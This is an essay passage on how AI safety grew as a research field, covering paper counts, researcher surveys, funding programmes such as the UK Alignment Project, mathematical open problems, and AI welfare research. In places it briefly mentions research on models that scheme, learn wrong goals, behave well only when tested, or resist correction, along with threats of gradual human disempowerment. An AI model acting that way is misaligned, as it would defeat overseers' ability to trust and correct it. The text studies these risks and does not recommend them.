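In 2025 the number of safety papers overtook the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213. Over the six years, 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where reviewers from the wider field had to approve them.

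A language model sorted the papers, so the exact figures are uncertain. A second model often disagreed about whether safety was a paper's main aim or a side note. But the error would have to grow enormously from year to year to produce a 38-fold rise.

Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. The original argument for existential risk is hard to find among them. Silva and Oduro counted only 28 papers in six years on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons and ways to control a model that may be working against its developers. They left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of that work.

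### What counts as AI safety?

Other researchers have counted papers from the same conferences and got different results. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then judged relevant. When Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27 per cent met Silva and Oduro's definition.

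Silva and Oduro put nearly a third of the 1,882 papers under "reliability", which includes work on robustness, such as training an image classifier to cope with blurred photographs. Roytburg and Miller would normally call that work safety, because an unreliable system can do harm, but Silva and Oduro reserve the word for highly capable systems. They put about another third under general machine learning, because those papers used safety vocabulary in some other sense.

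Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also defined AI safety broadly. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers connected to 11 influential ones, and read what was left after screening. Of the 383 papers they kept, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and power stations safer, and that tying it to existential risk drives away people who could contribute.

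Their search terms partly produced this result, since searching for "robust" turns up many papers on robustness. They did drop papers that gave no safety reason for the work. But they also left out web forums and most preprints, so they searched mainly where people who worry about extinction publish least. Their review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but not how important the worry is to people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

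In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think that people in the field are inconsistent about what it includes. Many would accept that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but in practice they often treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want them to apply the broader definition, arguing that the name affects whom researchers read and work with, and whom governments consult as experts. Kirk-Giannini had held the Center for AI Safety's fellowship for philosophers, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

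The size of the field depends heavily on how AI safety is defined. If it includes all work that reduces harm, then the 1,213 ethics papers of 2025 count too, and safety and ethics together make up at least 12 per cent of that year's papers. AI safety is barely present at these conferences if the term covers only catastrophic risks.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the meaning of "safety" has widened, without taking a side on what it should mean. "Concept creep" is a psychologist's term for the way words about harm come to cover new kinds of harm and milder ones. "Bullying", for example, now covers adults in offices and single incidents. Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. People now also apply the word to systemic injustice and existential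 risk, which are new kinds of harm, and to effects on mental wellbeing, which are milder. Fearnley and Habli think AI itself caused much of this change, because a chatbot can do kinds of harm that a railway signal can't.

Engineers have always counted deaths, so extinction is new only in its scale and in the lack of any past accident to learn from. Engineers have seen the meaning of "safety" widen to include extinction, while people who came to the subject through Yudkowsky started with extinction and have seen the meaning widen to include almost everything else.

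### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They labelled each author "safety", "ethics" or "mixed" based on the terms in that person's papers, and looked at the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the sample. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors with the same label, well above what they got by shuffling the labels at random. A few people account for many of the collaborations between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within the same label rose to 90.7 per cent.

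The camps are less closed than that suggests, because just over half of the 4,564 authors were "mixed". Researchers in any specialism also mostly write with one another, so judging whether 83 per cent is unusual would require the same figure for two other neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics. A comparison with random labels is a much easier test to pass.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Bo and her colleagues recruited mainly at a conference meant to bring the two sides together, so the gap is probably wider among people who don't attend such meetings.

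### What do AI researchers think about extinction?

Conference papers show what researchers work on, but learning what they believe requires surveys, and the two largest recent ones seem to contradict each other.

AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for one version of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal article on the survey that 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved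 a higher priority.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026): "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named hype, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

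Both results can be true, because a researcher may give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as prophets and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. That is fair, but asking them for a single worry also hides information, such as which dangers they rank second.

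The people who answered either survey may not have been typical. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4 per cent, though they report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started. AI Impacts got a 15 per cent response rate by offering payment and sending reminders. It did not mention risk in the invitation, but some people refused once they saw the questions. One was Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the 2009 panel and received one of the Future of Life Institute's first safety grants. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

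If enough people like Dietterich refused, the median would be too high. AI Impacts has a good answer to the related suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

That is somewhat at odds with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, which found that the experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. A single survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or whether only people who are already worried learn them.

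In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, which covered a broader range of outcomes than the earlier surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than human extinction. The two large surveys are already dated, because AI has become far more capable since. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but was still preparing the results in October 2025.

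### Research outside the universities

Much safety research never appears in a journal or at a conference. Companies and non-profits do this work and publish it on their own websites, on preprint servers or on LessWrong.

The most obvious reason for researchers to join AI companies is access to models. According to Transformer, less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers who want to study how the strongest models behave therefore have good reason to join the companies that own them, though even some employees have little more access than academics. The companies also pay better. A doctoral student in computer science gets about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

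Researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years are in a hurry. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes their attitude as "We can't be standing around writing." Journals and conferences also offer less than they did in 2011, when the Singularity Institute's supporters argued over whether to publish in journals. Most machine-learning researchers now post a preprint first, so everyone interested has usually seen the important papers before the conference. The main difference is that safety researchers more often skip peer review after posting the preprint.

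Researchers who post their work on the forums gain speed and get long, detailed comments within days. Newcomers don't need a professor to take them on. Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Such programmes give AI safety the repeated contact with recruits that Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs, without requiring a university department.

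But these researchers give up some independence. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before release and commented mostly on how they would look. Researchers learned to avoid projects that they might not be allowed to publish. Journal referees can be slow and wrong, but they are independent of the author's employer.

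Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research avoid that problem, but they depend on a small circle of donors, and their staff know one another well. METR tests the leading companies' models, and its founder and several of its researchers used to work at such companies. Their experience helps them understand what they are testing, but an outsider may wonder how strictly they will judge former colleagues' work.

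The work is also easier to miss. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, warned that researchers were more likely to reinvent ideas because so many were scattered across preprints, blogs and blog comments. The public also has less reason to trust people who lack the usual credentials and whose work no independent referee has checked. Of the benefits Muehlhauser cited in his 2011 case for journals, the movement now has money and recruits without much help from peer review, but it still gets less outside criticism than it could.

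### Did the strategy work, or did AI improve?

People in AI safety spent two decades on books, conferences, grants and friendlier wording. Over the same period, AI went from a disappointment to one of the world's largest industries. Comparing the dates helps show which did more to get AI safety accepted.

| Period | Deliberate efforts | Advances in AI | Change in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | Singularity Institute; Future of Humanity Institute; papers for machine ethicists | Slow, by researchers' own account | Leading AI researchers advise reassuring the public (2009) |
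| 2012–2015 | *Superintelligence*; Puerto Rico conference; first grants | Neural networks transform image recognition (2012) | Publications begin to rise around 2015 |
| 2016–2021 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Berkeley center | AlphaGo beats a champion at Go (2016); GPT-3 (2020) | Growth continues, but safety is only 0.5% of conference papers in 2020 |
| 2022–2025 | Fellowship for philosophers; statement on extinction; much larger grants | ChatGPT (November 2022) | Share of conference papers reaches 6.4% |

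The years before 2012 are the best evidence that strategy alone was not enough to get AI safety accepted. The movement had an institute, donors, an Oxford research centre and a written programme, but hardly anyone in machine learning worked on its problems. It also made mistakes and had little money by later standards, so a better campaign might have done more.

The rise around 2015 is much harder to explain. Juric and colleagues find a significant increase in research from 2015, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find growth from 2016. The Puerto Rico conference and "Concrete Problems" date from those years, but neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assume this was part of the cause. The topics that grew also suggest causes outside the movement. Juric and colleagues find that interpretability contributed most of the growth, driven by near-term uses in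 fields such as medicine and transport. Research on reward hacking and on ways to interrupt a machine, which was closer to the movement's own concerns, remained small. Publications on AI ethics were already rising quickly by 2010, before AI safety's donors noticeably influenced academic research. So researchers could become interested in AI's harms without the argument about superintelligence.

Silva and Oduro's figures allow a better test of what caused the jump after 2023. If the movement had persuaded machine-learning researchers to adopt its original programme, there should be many more papers on agent foundations, the abstract mathematics that MIRI favoured, but the number rose only from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Over the same years, papers on testing, attacking and restraining models rose from about six to about 770, which accounts for some 60 per cent of the whole increase.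 Most of these papers are about language models. A student can try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, measure how often the trick works and submit the result by the next deadline. Fujimura's account of doable problems would predict this growth, which depended on there being chatbots to attack.

But public excitement about AI can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT drew attention to bias and privacy as well as safety, yet ethics stayed at 5 to 7 per cent of accepted papers throughout. One possible reason safety in particular gained is that companies needed models that followed instructions and refused dangerous requests. Another is that donors were paying for safety research and training people to do it.

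The dates don't show whether funding or ChatGPT mattered more. Open Philanthropy had been making grants for AI safety since 2015, yet safety was still a tiny share of the papers in 2020. That delay doesn't rule out funding as the main cause, because doctoral students take years to train. A student who started on a grant in 2019 might well have published a first important paper in 2024, just when ChatGPT's influence reached the conferences.

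In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023. A great deal of campaigning and the most impressive advances AI had yet made seem not to have changed the typical researcher's view. A median can hide changes at the extremes, and many people probably say "5 per cent" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Still, the number of safety papers rose without any sign that belief in the danger had risen too, so persuasion is a poor explanation for the growth.

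The change may have been in how much researchers were willing to say. In 2016, half of those who answered an anonymous survey already gave a terrible outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, when raising the subject could make a colleague think them crazy. Strategy could explain this change fairly well, because an open letter with eminent signatures can show worried researchers that respectable people are worried too, even if it persuades no one of the danger. ChatGPT would also have made the subject easier to raise, and leading scientists signed the statement on extinction only six months after ChatGPT's release.

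The clearest effects of strategy are smaller and more specific. One is that philosophers did more work on AI safety after the 2023 fellowship. Donors also created most of the non-profits and training programmes, which do much of the research on scheming and dangerous capabilities that the conferences lack. Companies might have had little reason to start such research, because it doesn't help sell products and can embarrass them.

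The AI safety movement also contributed to the technical progress that helped it gain acceptance, so its strategy and that progress are not competing explanations. Some of the people who worked out how to train models on human preferences were worried about long-term risk. ChatGPT depended on that method, and it then brought more researchers to AI safety than any open letter had. Other engineers would probably have made language models useful eventually, but nobody can say how much later, or whether they would have called the problem "alignment".

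## What are people building new research fields doing with this experience?

AI safety now has plenty of machine-learning researchers. In 2025 and 2026, its supporters set out to recruit from disciplines that had hardly taken part, such as pure mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Over the same period, a smaller group has been building a field that studies whether AI systems could be harmed. Many of that field's leaders came from AI safety, so they have seen some of the earlier mistakes firsthand.

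### An invitation to mathematicians

In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine invited colleagues to work on AI safety. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) arranges the subject by branch of mathematics, so that a probabilist or an algebraist can turn straight to the relevant pages. Each part ends with open problems that need no experience of AI safety.

Levine wants AI to be "legible" (people can understand how it works inside), "steerable" (they can change its behaviour in predictable ways) and "cooperative". These are "intentionally dry terms" that mathematicians might be able to define and measure. Levine also appeals to mathematicians' self-image. An "artisanal" mathematician values a proof for its beauty, and an "industrial" one uses AI to produce more proofs. Levine invites both to try being a "civic" mathematician, who asks which theorems would do the most good. In a footnote,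 Levine warns that mathematicians have marginalised their own field before by treating subjects such as cryptography and mathematical statistics as belonging to other fields.

The easiest problem to explain concerns an agent that learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained it to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to move right. Levine reduces the game to a single line and places the coin at random in a fraction ε of the training games. The problem is to find how likely a small neural network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin".

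For the simplest programs, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, the answer depends on how the designer describes the game to the program. Suppose the coin never moves during training, so ε is 0.

- The program might receive one number, the coin's position minus its own. This is always positive in training, so the program learns to go right when the number is positive. If someone then puts the coin on its left, the number becomes negative and the program goes left, to the coin.
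- The program might instead have a separate on/off input for every square where it could stand and every square where the coin could lie. Training strengthens "go right" for each square it stands on and never changes the weights for coin squares it hasn't seen. If someone puts the coin on its left, it still goes right.

Both programs get perfect scores in training. When Levine wrote, nobody could give the corresponding answer for a network with just two neurons in its hidden layer.

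This is a doable problem in Fujimura's sense, since a mathematician can start on it with pencil and paper. But a two-neuron network is much simpler than a language model, so even an elegant answer may reveal little about language models.

Another problem comes from the kind of mathematics that MIRI favoured. Two programs play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Each can read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other, but in fact they cooperate:

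1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. The formal system in which they search for proofs can verify this.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ.
4. So a proof of φ exists, and both cooperate.

Yampolskiy and Fox had worried that the same theorem would stop a machine from trusting its successors. Yudkowsky, Christiano and four coauthors produced the FairBot result. Levine asks how long the proofs would have to be. The computer scientists who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 often wanted efficient methods that would help with real systems. Mathematicians may be a better audience for this work because they are used to valuing a surprising theorem before anyone has a use for it.

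Levine is also more open about the danger than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was. The introduction describes how people might gradually lose power. Companies that hand decisions to machines they don't understand could outcompete those that don't. Once companies and armies consist mostly of AI agents, their goals may drift away from ours. A footnote suggests that it may be safest not to build superhuman machines until there is a sound science of AI. A mathematician doesn't need any of this to solve the coin problem, but it explains why Levine cares about the problem.

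Finding problems was the easy part. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable wrote about 200 pages of them in one night, and OpenAI's model Sol checked whether they were open, well posed and relevant. Sol also found a gap in a published proof behind the FairBot question, and the proof's author, Andrew Critch, corrected it. In 2005 a student who accepted the argument about superintelligence had almost no problems they could work on, but a mathematician in 2026 has to choose among many that an AI model may soon solve.

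### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, offered funding to many disciplines at once. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Its *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, which the institute chose partly because it thought people in AI safety underrated them. They include cryptography, computational complexity, economics, probability and cognitive science, as well as familiar subjects such as interpretability.

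Like Levine, UK AISI told researchers to go straight to their own discipline, and it described the problem differently to each. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* presents alignment to economists as a matter of finding incentives that lead strategic machines to good outcomes. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* focuses on what researchers can prove about methods in which people or weaker machines supervise stronger ones. Its *Cognitive Science* starts from the limited attention and predictable biases of the people who judge a model's answers during training, because the model may learn from their mistakes.

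This framing is careful, but the original worry is still visible. One of the programme's two defining questions is how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things "even when they may attempt to carry out such actions". In 2016 it was mostly MIRI that thought about machines resisting their makers, and now a government pays cryptographers to do so. Ministers described the programme to the public differently, as a way to build trust in a technology that would shorten medical scans and create jobs.

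The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study, among other things, "memory design". Their theories of incentives usually deal with people, who can't choose to forget, but engineers can decide what a machine remembers.

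Many of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants were too small to pay for a graduate student. UK AISI's Alignment Project avoided that mistake. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* offers £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing time, and welcomes researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Each shortlisted applicant also spent four weeks improving the proposal with a UK AISI expert, which gave newcomers some of the personal contact that Frickel and Gross think a movement needs.

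The other terms are less suited to building a field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months when the institute itself funds them. A grant can support doctoral students while they work on the project, but not for a whole four-year doctorate. The institute pays monthly in arrears, which a university can manage more easily than a small non-profit. Researchers own what they invent but must let the Project use it for free. The funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication.

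The funders include companies whose products the researchers may study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic has contributed from the start. Any funder may score applications by its own criteria. There is no sign that a company has blocked a project, but economists who are new to the subject may not know how often people in AI safety have worried about relying on AI companies for money.

A February 2026 government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second funding round that summer. UK AISI has since closed applications. In *The Alignment Project*, it says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. More than 700 teams had proposed alignment research and been turned down. Some probably only wanted the money, but a cryptographer who was interested in the research and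 improved a rejected proposal would have had nowhere obvious to send it.

### Meetings and standards of evidence

People in AI safety have also tried to build their own institutions. Levine's guide to the field lists a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment called ILIAD, a month-long course with a similar name, and a series of workshops run by the non-profit FAR AI, but no journal. A mathematician who solves the coin problem can present the result at ILIAD, but will probably still send it to a mathematics journal or a machine-learning conference, because hiring committees know those.

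In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University calls for the field to have its own standards of evidence. Navaie argues that ordinary AI researchers show what a system can do, usually on average, whereas safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even in the worst case. A score of 99.9 per cent would be excellent for an image classifier, but for a system that could cause a catastrophe, the remaining 0.1 per cent is what matters. Such a system might also behave well only because someone is testing it.

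Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring guide that journals, funders and laboratories could apply to papers. He bases the code on the sociologist Robert Merton's account of science, in which researchers share their findings, judge work by its method rather than its author, and question all claims systematically. The code allows four levels of disclosure because some results could help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets. A good score would certify only that outsiders can inspect and challenge the evidence, not that a system is safe.

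To see how far current work falls short, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case results, but none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. Navaie treats this as the best evidence that the field needs the code. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because other scientists normally replicate a finding after it is published, so a new paper can rarely cite a replication. Navaie was also the only scorer and did not score ordinary AI papers for comparison. A larger study with two scorers is under way.

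Navaie recognizes that the first laboratory to adopt the code would be at a disadvantage, because it would do more work than its competitors and reveal more weaknesses. Journals or funders could avoid this by requiring everyone to follow the code, but a field that publishes so much without peer review has few journals that could enforce such a rule. Holding safety papers to rules that no other machine-learning paper follows would also give newcomers from the wider field another reason to stay out.

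### Sixty years of AI rights

In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much sooner than anyone expected. Scholars have returned to the subject many times since, often without knowing about earlier work. Harris (2022) tells this history in *The History of AI Rights Research* to help the field grow. Harris works at the Sentience Institute, which wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, including sentient machines.

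Harris started from the publications in an earlier literature review, read the works they cited, and used Google Scholar to find later works that cited them. Harris also searched the full texts of 270 of the review's 294 publications for names and phrases. "Science fiction" appears in 101 of them and Isaac Asimov in 71, so this field shares the association with science fiction that embarrassed the early Singularity Institute. Harris knew Frickel and Gross's theory but did not test it.

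The history of work on how people should treat robots has about a dozen strands, including environmental ethics, animal ethics, law, transhumanism and research on how people actually treat robots. Several began independently. In 2007 Steve Petersen, who later replied to Bostrom on superintelligence, called the ethics of robot servants "strangely neglected" but missed most of the earlier work on legal rights. Mark Coeckelbergh and Johnny Søraker developed similar theories in the same philosophy department in the Netherlands, and neither cited the other. Machine ethicists were already discussing how robots should treat people in the 2000s and could have also taken up how people should treat robots, but some of the field's founders mostly set that question aside.

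Harris finds that authors became influential in two ways. Bostrom and the legal scholar Lawrence Solum wrote little about AI rights, but they connected the topic to questions that many people cared about, in areas where they already had a reputation. The philosophers David Gunkel and Luciano Floridi wrote about it repeatedly. Many of their publications attracted little notice for years, but they slowly accumulated citations. Several early articles that treated AI rights directly, without connecting it to another debate, remained obscure for a long time.

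These patterns are plausible, but Harris found them by looking at people who had succeeded. A search that follows citations could easily miss someone who wrote about robot rights for twenty years without finding a reader. Harris accepts that either strategy can fail.

Harris advises researchers to copy these strategies, explore legal rights, and take part in neighbouring fields by attending their conferences and citing their work. Articles on law have often been cited more, though this may be because legal scholars cite more. Harris also recommends specialised journals, conferences and institutes, partly because researchers who spend their time in neighbouring fields may drift away from the subject. The field had almost none of these.

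Harris is cautious about explaining why interest in AI rights grew. Publications on the subject began to rise exponentially around 2000, but total academic publications had been rising exponentially throughout the twentieth century, and computing power had been for decades. The first news event that several of the publications mention happened in 2006, after the rise had begun. Citations are also an uncertain guide to influence, because authors sometimes leave out a work that gave them an idea, or add one they found only after finishing. Harris warns against putting much weight on lessons from any single history.

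### What the AI welfare field has built

Researchers now speak of "AI welfare" or "digital minds" more often than robot rights. In 2025 a person planning to start an organisation for the field asked an online forum which of AI safety's mistakes it should avoid. AI safety's founders had no similar field to learn from in 2000. The organiser thought they had done well overall but mentioned a common complaint that they had built a training system mostly for researchers. A field also needs people who can run organisations, advise governments and explain the subject to the public. The organiser worried that AI welfare could easily sound like a fringe concern, and that the public was already forming its own views.

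By early 2026, AI welfare had a research non-profit, Eleos, which ran its own conference. Another conference covered both animals and digital minds. New York University had a centre for the ethics of nonhuman minds, and Anthropic had assessed the possible welfare of its model Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. Newcomers could apply for fellowships, some through AI safety programmes such as MATS. Guides to the field described careers in policy, operations and communication as well as research, but said that few such jobs existed yet.

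The field also began with better academic connections than AI safety had. David Chalmers has argued that language models probably lack important features of consciousness, but that more advanced systems could plausibly be conscious within a decade. Jeff Sebo, Jonathan Birch and other philosophers with university posts work on the subject, as do prominent sceptics such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. In 2025 Lucius Caviola surveyed 67 experts, and most of them thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that computers with subjective experience would exist by 2050. Many of them already worked on digital minds, so other scientists may be less confident.

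The field's main weakness is that researchers can't easily measure what they care about. To judge whether an animal feels pain, biologists can check whether it tends its wounds or gives up food to avoid an injury. Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews point out that such tests fail for language models, because the models have learned from human writing, including discussions of which behaviour convinces people that something is conscious.

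Researchers can do experiments on narrower questions than whether a machine can suffer. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Sometimes it could name the concept. This is evidence that the model has a limited ability to report on its own internal states, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything. A researcher could study this ability for years without a view on machine suffering, just as engineers can work on reward hacking without a view on extinction.

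### Join a field or found one?

People who join an existing discipline get access to its journals, students and jobs, but its members decide what counts as good work. The newcomers' subject may then drift towards what those members already value. Genetic toxicologists came to study cancer more than the gene pool, and the US government's nanotechnology programme mostly left out Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea. Levine's mathematicians could likewise drift towards tiny-network problems that are beautiful but unrelated to safety.

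Researchers who form a separate field can keep working on their original question, but they may become isolated. Cryonics supporters made enemies of the cryobiologists they most needed, and AI safety researchers who avoided conferences sometimes reinvented existing methods. Founding a field is also expensive. Bioethicists managed it partly because hospitals and courts wanted their advice, but no one is yet required to consult experts on chatbot welfare.

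Harris advises publishing in established fields while also having a few institutions whose staff keep working on the original question. The Alignment Project does only the first. It pays economists to work on alignment for a year or two but leaves them in economics departments, where their next promotion will probably depend on other economists. Without another grant, many may go back to their old subjects.

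AI welfare is closer to Harris's plan, but it has joined most closely with the established field of AI safety, and the aims of the two fields can conflict. Safety researchers deceive models about their situation to see how they behave, and they want to be able to retrain any model or switch it off. If a model had interests, some of this might wrong it. A researcher who concluded that safety work wronged models might have to explain this to the programme that had trained them, or to the company whose models they needed to study.
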